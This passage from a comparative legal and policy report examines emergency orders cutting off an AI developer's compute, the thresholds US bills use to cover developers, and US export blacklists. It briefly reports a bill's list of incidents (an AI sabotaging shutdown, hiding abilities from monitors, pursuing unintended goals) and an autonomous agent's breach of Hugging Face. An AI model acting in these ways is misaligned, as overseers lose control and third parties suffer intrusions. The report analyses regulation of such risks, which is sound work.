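The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power anyway in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), because conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion. According to Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, ESMA may act only against a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or to financial stability, and only if national authorities have not dealt with it or cannot. The regulation also requires ESMA to consider whether a restriction would do more harm than good to the markets, consult the board that monitors risks to the financial system, and review the measure at least every three months. Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014) quotes the central finding that the powers were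 "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review" and so complied with *Meroni*.

An EU agency could therefore probably suspend cloud services to an AI developer in an emergency, if the law defined the emergency, required the agency to check that national authorities had failed to deal with it, and made the order lapse unless the agency renewed it. The agency could decide whether Larkfield's model met the definition, but not which dangers are worth preventing or at what cost to industry. Even this is uncertain, because ESMA regulates a type of trade rather than a single company. When it used Article 28 in the market crash of 2020, it only lowered the size at which investors had to report short positions. An order that could bankrupt Larkfield is much more severe, so the court might demand tighter conditions.

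### "Prescribed by law"

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Germany and the United Kingdom, lets a state limit freedom of expression only by measures "prescribed by law". It sets similar conditions for limits on privacy and property, and it protects the property of companies as well as individuals.

The European Court of Human Rights explained the phrase in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper planned an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, and an English court banned publication because families were still suing the company that had sold it. The European Court held that a law must be accessible, and precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, if necessary with legal advice. It did not require certainty, because a law that is too rigid cannot keep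 up with events. The English rules on contempt of court met this standard, although judges had developed them case by case. The Court still held, by 11 votes to 9, that the ban violated the Convention, because the UK had not shown that it was necessary.

*Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom* (2010) matters more for the Minister's clause. The Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior police officer authorise searches across a whole area if the officer considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism. Any constable there could then search anyone without suspicion. In 2003, police used the power on a student and a journalist near an arms fair in London. British courts upheld the searches, but the Strasbourg court held that they had no proper basis in law. "Expedient" meant no more than helpful, so nobody had to assess whether the searches were necessary. Judicial review was a weak safeguard because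 constables needed no reason for a search, which made it hard to prove that they had misused the power. Police searched more than 117,000 people under the power in 2007–08.

The Minister's clause uses the same word and has the same weakness. In the Minister's defence, the risk of casual abuse is smaller than with thousands of street searches, because an order against one company is a rare, formal decision that the Minister would have to defend in court with reasons. This defence would be stronger if the statute itself required written reasons. After *Gillan*, the UK Parliament rewrote the search power. To authorise searches, a senior officer must now reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the searches necessary to prevent it, and no authorisation may last longer than 14 days. Larkfield's legislature could make nearly the same changes in a sentence or two.

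### Powers that a court cannot strike down

The UK Parliament may delegate as much power as it likes. If the Minister's clause were an Act of Parliament, British judges could declare it incompatible with the Convention, but it would stay in force until Parliament changed it. The judges could still decide how far the Minister's power extends.

In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they received for milk. A statute let the minister refer such complaints to a committee, and he refused to refer theirs. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that even when a statute states no limit on a minister's discretion, the minister must use it to promote the statute's policy and may not frustrate that policy. *Padfield* would help Larkfield if it could prove that the Minister really wanted to punish it for refusing a government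 contract, but it would usually struggle to find the evidence.

In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court quashed an asset-freezing order because ministers had stretched the general words of a statute. The United Nations Act 1946 let the government make orders that were "necessary or expedient" for carrying out Security Council decisions. The Council had told states to freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts, but the Treasury also froze those of people it reasonably suspected. The Court held that such general words do not authorise so serious an interference with basic rights, and that Parliament must openly accept responsibility for one. Parliament did so about two weeks later, in an emergency Act that restored the freezes. Like the US major questions doctrine, the ruling required clear authorisation from the legislature but did not prevent the legislature from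 giving it. The Minister's clause expressly allows an order to cut off computing services, so *Ahmed* gives Larkfield little help unless the Minister also tries to freeze its bank account.

### Proportionality and the choice of target

Proportionality is the test of whether a measure serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than it needs to. It developed in German administrative law, and courts now use versions of it across Europe and in many other countries. Lord Reed set out the standard British version in 2013, drawing on a Canadian judgment. His four questions, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) goes through in detail, run roughly as follows:

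1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a basic right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim well enough?
4. Does the benefit justify the harm to the people affected?

The Minister could easily show that protecting power stations is a legitimate aim. A rational connection to that aim would be harder to show, because an attacker could use a competitor's model instead. Larkfield would also suggest milder measures, such as an order to block hacking requests or to limit the model to customers it has checked. The Minister would then have to show that the remaining benefit justified possibly ending the company.

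Lord Reed wrote these questions in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), which is also the closest British precedent for cutting a company off from its suppliers. In October 2009, the Treasury ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. In the year to March 2009, the bank had issued letters of credit worth about $11 billion, around a quarter of that amount for business through the UK. The bank estimated that the order cost it $25 million a year in revenue, and it could not withdraw €183 million deposited with its London subsidiary.

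The statute behind the order, the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, was much better than the Minister's clause. The Treasury had to reasonably believe that weapons development in a foreign country posed a significant risk to British interests, and its order had to be proportionate to that risk. An order of this severity lapsed after 28 days unless Parliament approved it, and after a year in any case. The bank could challenge it in the High Court. But the Act gave the Treasury very little guidance on whom to target. The UK Supreme Court notes that once the Treasury had identified a dangerous country, it could target any business there.

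The Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four. Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, accepted that a bank might unknowingly finance a weapons programme, but said this was a general risk of banking that comparable Iranian banks also posed. The Treasury had not explained why it singled out Bank Mellat, and in court it defended the order on different grounds from those it had given Parliament. The majority called the choice arbitrary and irrational. The four dissenters, including Lord Reed, thought the Treasury deserved wide latitude on such a subject and had good reasons for not restricting every Iranian bank.

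The judges split differently over procedure, holding by six votes to three that the Treasury should have warned the bank and let it respond before making the order. A minister can skip this step if the statute excludes it, or if a warning would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. Here a warning would have been practical and would not have defeated the purpose, since the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order. The dissenters replied that Parliament had designed a detailed procedure without this step, and that judges should not add it.

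| Judges | Was the choice of target unlawful? | Should the Treasury have given notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sumption, Hale, Kerr, Clarke | Yes | Yes |
| Carnwath | Yes | No |
| Neuberger, Dyson | No | Yes |
| Hope, Reed | No | No |

The precedent strongly supports Larkfield, because the Minister singled it out when three competitors posed the same danger and gave it no chance to respond. But the precedent has a drawback, since the Minister could cure the unequal treatment by cutting off all four developers. The dissenters had a point that a government may reasonably start with one target and see whether that is enough. If the government has to justify the choice anyway, it should explain at the outset why it started with that target.

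Bank Mellat also did not win until June 2013, more than two years after the order had expired in October 2010. An AI developer that lost its computing power for even a few months might be out of business by the time it won.

The government won a more recent case in the UK Supreme Court, *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). A month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Foreign Secretary froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen who had business links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. Four of five judges upheld the freeze. They held that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate, not just whether the minister acted rationally. But they gave ministers wide latitude on national security and foreign relations, and Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* quotes them extending it to all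 four proportionality questions.

This margin makes a rational connection easy to show. The government had to show only that freezing Shvidler's assets could plausibly contribute to the combined effect of all the sanctions, not that it would change Russian policy. The majority accepted that the freeze would discourage others from associating with the Russian elite. It agreed that the effect on Shvidler's family was drastic, but thought sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work.

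Lord Leggatt dissented. He saw no rational link between freezing Shvidler's money and restraining Russia, and thought judges were abdicating their responsibility if they let ministers decide whether the ministers' own orders struck a fair balance. According to the Law Gazette, he also wrote that courts should be slow to accept punishing an innocent person to influence others. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares his dissent to Lord Atkin's in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime case in which the other judges refused to examine a minister's reasons for detaining a man. Later judges accepted Lord Atkin's view, which is some reason to doubt that the 2025 majority's view will last.

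*Shvidler* would help the Minister most if Larkfield had foreign owners or foreign military customers. It would help less with a domestic safety order, because ministers can't claim special knowledge of diplomacy there and a court can hear from technical experts on both sides. The majority also did not overrule *Bank Mellat*, so Larkfield could still demand a reason for leaving its competitors unrestricted, though a confidential intelligence report might supply one.

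### One clause in six systems

The table below shows how each system's rules would apply to the Minister's clause and to the order against Larkfield. The EU row is for a version of the clause that gives the power to an agency instead of a minister. The entries are predictions, and those for India and South Africa are the least certain.

| System | The clause | The order against Larkfield | Where the main defect lies |
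|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably fails: nobody can foresee when the Minister will act | Probably disproportionate, and unequal without a good reason for sparing the competitors | Statute |
| European Union | Fails under *Meroni*: the agency would decide for itself which dangers justify a cut-off | A court could annul it for lack of reasons or proportionality | Statute |
| European Convention | Probably fails under *Gillan*: "expedient" sets no real limit | Even with a better clause, the state must show that it is proportionate | Statute |
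| United Kingdom | Stays in force, though judges may declare it incompatible with the Convention | Probably fails under *Bank Mellat*, for singling out Larkfield and giving no notice, unless secret intelligence justifies both | Decision |
| India | Open to attack under *Hamdard*, but a court may find enough guidance in the stated purposes | Open to attack as unequal treatment | Either |
| South Africa | Probably fails under *Dawood* if it limits a constitutional right, unless the court accepts the argument from expertise | Probably unfair, because Larkfield had no chance to respond | Both |

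## Which measurable criteria can identify a developer?

Most of the courts in those six systems would ask why the Minister cut off Larkfield but spared three competitors whose models were just as dangerous. Drafters can answer much of that question in advance by identifying developers with criteria that outsiders can measure. The five main options are the compute that went into a model, the developer's spending and revenue, what its models can do in tests, its past incidents or conduct, and who owns or controls it.

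*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to choose criteria based on what they want a law to achieve. Headcount or revenue can serve for a law meant to spare start-ups, while a law against misuse should use test results. The report then considers when a quantity first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many gave no sign of complying.

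| Criterion | What it measures | Who can check it | When it is known | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of the effort behind a model | The developer, and whoever runs the chips | Before training starts | Misses small models with strong abilities |
| Spending and revenue | The size of the developer's AI business | Auditors and tax authorities | When the accounts close, though budgets give warning | Misses cheap models and laboratories that sell nothing |
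| Tested abilities | What a model can do | Anyone with access to the model and an agreed test | Usually after training | Developers may avoid looking for dangers |
| Incidents and conduct | Harm or rule-breaking so far | Investigators, if somebody reports it | After the event | Rewards silence, and comes too late for the first disaster |
| Ownership or control | Who can give the developer orders | Company registries and investment screeners | At any time, until the shares change hands | Does not measure danger, and control can be secret |

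### Training compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

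A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations to train. That is well above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, but only about a third of the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

The estimate can be far too high for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider who knew only the total size would calculate 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the FRONTIER Act applied.

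A developer has to book its chips in advance, so it knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use, and the law can impose duties from the first day. The company that runs the chips can check the figure. But the formula covers only the main training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that later stages, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), once took about 1 per cent of the total and had reached an estimated 10 to 20 per cent by mid-2025. They also ask whether to count the compute used to produce synthetic data (training data that one model writes for another), and how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), reinforcement learning and other substantial changes, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

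A more basic problem is that, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research had found that models above 10²⁶ operations were especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation after GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

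### Spending and revenue

Spending seems easier to measure because auditors already check company accounts. The FRONTIER Act counts all spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it for tax. A developer therefore can't get under the threshold by spreading the cost of a data centre over ten years. If the company also rents part of the data centre to banks, somebody must still decide how much of the cost counts as AI development. Because security and evaluation count too, a developer just below the threshold could cross it by testing its models more carefully.

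Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees when they wrote, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build a very influential model. A total revenue threshold would cover a supermarket chain that was only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the supermarket, but it would also miss a developer that builds something dangerous cheaply.

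A revenue test can miss a laboratory that builds a dangerous model before it sells anything. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act relied heavily on revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* describes the draft's test as requiring a frontier model and at least $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill requires much less revenue but adds a spending test.

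### Tested abilities

Of the measurable criteria, test results relate most directly to the dangers a safety law is meant to prevent. A law could cover any model that breaks into a replica of a power station's control system in an agreed test. Outsiders can repeat such a test if they have access to the model, though Bommasani and colleagues say it is not yet settled which evaluations are trustworthy enough. The law would also have to specify how long the model may run on each task.

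Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a model's abilities should decide whether a law applies at all. Researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and a dangerous ability may emerge during training, when it is hardest to test for. Their best argument is that a developer has a good reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one is what brings it under regulation. This is a serious objection to using test results alone, but a law can largely avoid it by requiring every developer above some level of compute or spending to run the tests, and basing restrictions on the results.

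### Incidents and conduct

A record of past incidents seems the fairest ground for a restriction, because it concerns something that actually happened. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
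- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These incidents are grounds for an order only against a developer that the bill's size tests already cover. The thresholds for deaths and damage are clear enough for an investigator to apply, but the last item sets no minimum harm. Read literally, it could cover an assistant that persistently tries to sell its users a subscription they didn't ask for.

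The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it can miss serious ones. Two days before its sponsors introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems that outsiders can use. The bill might therefore not apply to that breach.

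Incidents also tend to go unreported. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and others often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. An AI developer has more to lose, since its report could lead to a shutdown. The developer that monitors its models best will also have the longest record of incidents. Bommasani and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which protect those who report, and starting with a narrow list of reportable harms.

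### Ownership or foreign control

A state that wants to keep a technology from a rival country cares who controls the developer. A registry may show that a foreign state fund owns 15 per cent of a developer without showing that the fund can veto the choice of chief executive, or that the developer would collapse if the fund called in a loan. Control can also change with a single share sale after the agency has finished its investigation.

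Ownership is a poor guide to safety. A foreign government may get more by stealing from a domestically owned developer with weak security than it gets from a foreign-owned developer with good security. A test that counted every foreign shareholder would also catch almost any publicly traded company. Neither bill uses ownership to decide who is covered. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese developer that sells to Americans would face the same thresholds as an American one.

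### Three tests and three developers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. The text printed by the US House of Representatives defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. (The bill prints the number as "10✖26", but the sponsors' summary confirms that it means 10²⁶.) A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a very large frontier developer, those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

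The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a test that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic describes the proposal's scope in terms of dangerous abilities, but the test uses only compute and money. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

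The three tests give different results for three hypothetical developers. Larkfield is now a large company that sells its own model. Bexley is a rich laboratory that relies on investors' money and lets only its own staff use its model. Tarn is a small firm that adapts an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and sells the adapted version to hospitals.

| | Larkfield | Bexley | Tarn |
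|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²³, on top of another company's 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| AI spending, last three years | $14 billion | $4 billion | $20 million |
| AI spending, last year | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $8 million |
| Revenue, last three years | $9 billion | None | $30 million |
| Revenue, last year | $4 billion | None | $12 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Lowest tier | Lowest tier at most |
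| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's test requires high revenue or high spending, while the FRONTIER Act requires both. Under the bill, Bexley could spend $40 billion and, without high revenue, still stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would not need a published safety framework or an annual audit. It could still be subject to an emergency order, since those apply to every tier. The bill doesn't define revenue, so Bexley's tier might depend on whether the interest on its unspent billions counts.

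The FRONTIER Act counts a model's original training along with later changes, so Tarn's adapted model seems to be a frontier model. But it is unclear whether a small firm like Tarn "has trained" one by adding less than a thousandth of the compute. If it has, Tarn and thousands of similar firms would have to publish reports on their models' abilities and risks before selling them. In late 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, although most were too small to matter here.

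The Kill Switch bill would cover a software company that trains no models if it earned $500 million from a product built on a covered model. A developer with a new model, however, might escape coverage for a year, because the revenue must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to each system separately, a model released in January has no revenue to count.

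The Kill Switch bill's price test can also give different results for the same training run as computing prices change. At the H100 speeds used earlier, 10²⁶ operations take about 94 million chip-hours. That would cost $187 million at $2 an hour, well above the bill's threshold, but $94 million at $1 an hour, which is below it. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using prices at the start of training, but this bill refers only to the "prevailing" price.

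### Should the law look at the company instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend their preference for regulating the company by comparing frontier AI with banking. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing it badly. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on how the developer monitors and updates it.

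Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the system that monitors for misuse. One of the developer's models might contain the knowledge to make a pathogen but be unable to act on its own, while another could act but lacks the knowledge. Testing each model separately would miss the danger of using them together. Rules that apply to the whole company also avoid disputes over when an updated model becomes a new one, since the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it runs.

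Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. It would cover Bexley, as well as a new laboratory that planned to spend that much but had not yet done so. They expect the figure to need fewer changes than a compute threshold because companies change more slowly than models do.

Bommasani and colleagues had argued a few weeks earlier that tests based on the developer are generally undesirable. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Bommasani and colleagues object mainly to measures such as headcount that ignore how the AI industry works, and spending on AI research is a more specific measure. Their DeepSeek example remains a problem for any test based on size.

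Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would miss dangerous models from small developers if such abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without other countries' help. They would instead spend heavily on protecting infrastructure, and reserve company rules for the new risks that appear first at the frontier. That is reasonable, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls as fast as the higher estimates Barnett reports, their approach could start to miss dangerous models within a year or two.

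A legislature can also easily hide favouritism in a spending threshold, because there are so few frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten in the United States in 2025. A legislature that set the threshold at $12 billion instead of $10 billion might be exempting one of them.

A harsher restriction needs a different kind of criterion. Spending more than $1 billion is a fair reason to make Larkfield publish its safety tests, because a mistake would only create some paperwork, but it doesn't justify taking away Larkfield's chips. A law that cuts off developers could use size to decide whom to watch, but it should also require an official to find that a particular model, or the developer's own conduct, is dangerous.

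### Ways around a threshold

Whatever the law measures, some developers will try to stay just below the threshold, and others will fall below it unintentionally because they have found a more efficient method. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute several common techniques can save.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos found cases in which the student matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, and as a rule of thumb they assume a saving of up to tenfold. Larkfield could train a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keep it private, and sell a student that took only 3 × 10²⁵ to train. The FRONTIER Act would still cover Larkfield, because it had trained a frontier model. But a rival could collect the teacher's answers through an ordinary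 customer account and use them to build a similar student without being covered by the Act.

Proposals for handling distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model, would either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold or divide the threshold by ten when a developer uses distillation. The first rule is simpler, but developers may not know where all their training data came from, because AI-written text is now all over the internet. The second would apply the same reduction to a student that learned very little from its teacher as to one that copied it closely.

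Fine-tuning is a smaller loophole for general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that a developer must add about 14.4 per cent more compute before a model improves by a clearly detectable amount. They would therefore ignore fine-tuning until it adds up to more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. That would solve Tarn's problem, as its share is below 0.1 per cent. But a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve one narrow skill. Minerva, one of their examples, became much better at mathematics after extra training that used less than 10 per cent as much compute as the original. Fine-tuning might improve a dangerous skill just as much, so an exemption from duties based on scale shouldn't free Tarn from every safety rule.

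Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model think for longer or try a problem many times. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might do as well as one trained with 10²⁶. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1 million times the normal amount could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

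Running a model for a long time on every question is too expensive for a service with millions of users, but an attacker may have only one important question. One proposal is to count this compute too. However, a developer cannot know the total when it finishes training, because customers decide how long to run the model. It makes more sense to test the model with a generous allowance of thinking time and to ask cloud companies to watch for unusually heavy use.

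Larkfield could also avoid a spending threshold by dividing its $14 billion among four companies, each below the very large tier's $10 billion. Both bills try to prevent this by counting affiliates' spending. The Kill Switch bill defines an affiliate as any entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another. The FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that would exclude a subsidiary that Larkfield owns directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

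Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with such tricks, as they already do in banking and bankruptcy cases, and that a sham would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They are probably right about sham subsidiaries, but a real joint venture is harder to deal with. If four companies each pay for a quarter of a training run and none controls the others, the affiliate rules don't add their spending together. A compute test handles this case better because the number of operations used to train the model doesn't depend on who paid.

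### Who may move the line?

Since every threshold will go out of date, both bills let an official change theirs, but in nearly opposite ways.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds could only go up. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. An increase would need public notice and comment and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

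This one-way rule gives smaller developers certainty, but it works against the bill's aim of covering those who present catastrophic risk. More efficient training lets developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Even at the slowest rate Barnett reports, a model that needs just over 10²⁶ operations today would need about a third as many in a year. The Under Secretary could recognize that the model is dangerous but would have no power to lower the threshold to include it. The Under Secretary also could not replace compute with a better measure, although Bommasani and colleagues think the power to update a threshold should cover the measure as well as the number.

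The Kill Switch bill goes much further by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of both "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The $100 million and $500 million tests might therefore last only three months. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI for national security, what the systems can do, how developers release them, and "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". The exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use is the only part the Secretary cannot change.

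This would let the Secretary include Bexley, or a small developer with a dangerous model, without waiting for Congress. But the bill doesn't say what the new definitions should achieve, though a US court could probably find enough guidance in its focus on AI systems that people can't control. Larkfield still couldn't tell from the statute whether it will be covered next year. Similar uncertainty troubled courts in Germany and India. An official who can choose the factors in a definition can also more easily aim it at one company.

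Anthropic proposes a review of the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society, and wants procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion. Its framework doesn't specify how far the agency could move a threshold, or in which direction. It suggests requiring the agency to hold models of equal ability to the same standards, whoever made them, which neither bill's updating clause requires.

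## How do security blacklists add and remove names?

Governments that want to restrict foreign companies usually let officials choose the names rather than set thresholds. Two American lists matter most for AI. The Entity List cuts organisations off from US goods and technology, including chips. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly bars them from government contracts. Courts examine the Pentagon's list much more closely, although it usually does less damage to the companies on it.

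### Getting onto the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps the Entity List. To add an organisation under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials need reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. US courts use the same phrase for the evidence police need to stop and frisk someone, which is more than a hunch but much less than proof.

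The rule's examples include supporting terrorists, supplying weapons, and obstructing an American check on where exported goods ended up. None mentions AI, but they are only illustrations. An organisation can pose a significant risk through no fault of its own, for instance because its government won't let inspectors in. "Foreign policy interests" could cover almost any activity an administration dislikes, so a lot depends on who applies the standard.

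The End-User Review Committee decides which names to add. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury have seats, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Any member can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all the members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a majority, which is three votes whether four or five agencies take part. An agency that loses the vote can take the matter to a more senior committee, then to a board, and finally to the President. The procedure gives the company no role at any of these stages.

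BIS cannot use this rule to list a US person, so it could not add Larkfield to the Entity List if Larkfield were American. Commerce could still restrict exports of Larkfield's model, as it did with Anthropic's.

### Three AI listings from 2025

In January 2025 the committee listed ten companies belonging to Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) justifies the listing in one sentence, stating that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It names no model, military customer or contract. Zhipu replied that the listing would not have much effect on its business (Yicai Global, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*).

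Two months later the committee listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese cloud computing company. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives slightly fuller reasons. The academy had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The Inspur subsidiaries had helped develop supercomputers for military use. The listings applied at once, but goods already in transit had until 24 April to arrive.

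The consequences differed, and BIS did not explain why in its notices. It said it would presume against any licence for Zhipu and the academy, and would deny licences for the Inspur subsidiaries. The restrictions on the academy and the Inspur subsidiaries also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, which matters because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. The January notice did not extend Zhipu's restrictions to such goods.

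Inspur's parent company was added to the list in March 2023, but the subsidiaries stayed off it for two more years. BIS adopted a rule in September 2025 that would have covered companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it for a year that November, during a trade truce with China. A general test with an affiliate clause, like those in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, avoids some of this problem.

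These published reasons describe a kind of conduct but not the facts behind it. The committee may well have had detailed intelligence on all three organisations. But the sentence about Zhipu, read literally, would fit many other Chinese AI laboratories, so an outsider can't tell why the committee chose Zhipu.

### Getting off it

A listed organisation can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal. BIS (2008) first stated this right explicitly, in a rule that also widened the grounds for listing. BIS may remove the organisation if it has stopped the activity and is unlikely to start again, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. The committee votes under the same 30-day rule, but removal requires a unanimous vote.

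One agency can therefore block a removal that all the others support. The other agencies can take the dispute to the more senior committee, where a majority is enough, but the company can't. The reply to the company must state the decision and that it is final. The procedure doesn't require the reply to give reasons, and it doesn't entitle the company to a hearing or to see the evidence. Zhipu would have to rebut a one-sentence accusation without knowing which research had prompted it.

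Making removal harder than listing has some logic. If the committee wrongly removes a company, chips may leave the country for good, whereas it can correct a wrongful listing later. This reasoning holds only if the committee corrects its mistakes, and the unanimity rule makes that less likely. According to BIS, the committee reviews the whole list every year without waiting for requests, but each removal still needs a unanimous vote.

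Courts offer listed companies little help. Companies normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that lacks reasons or evidence (arbitrary-and-capricious review). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Entity List decisions from this review and from the usual public consultation. A company can still argue that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, but this rarely succeeds. After Commerce listed a subsidiary of the clothing maker Esquel over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, Esquel argued that the law did not allow listings on human rights grounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because any error was not obvious enough.

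A company can also rely on the US Constitution, but only if it has property or some other presence in the United States. A Chinese laboratory with no American office or bank account would probably have no case.

### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon can't sign contracts with a listed company, and from June 2027 it can't buy the company's goods through third parties. The June 2026 edition added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, and brought the total to 188 companies, according to NDTV's *US Court Bars Pentagon From Adding WuXi AppTec To China Military List*.

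Congress did not exempt this list from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges can ask whether the evidence supports each listing. Their rulings have varied with the quality of the evidence.

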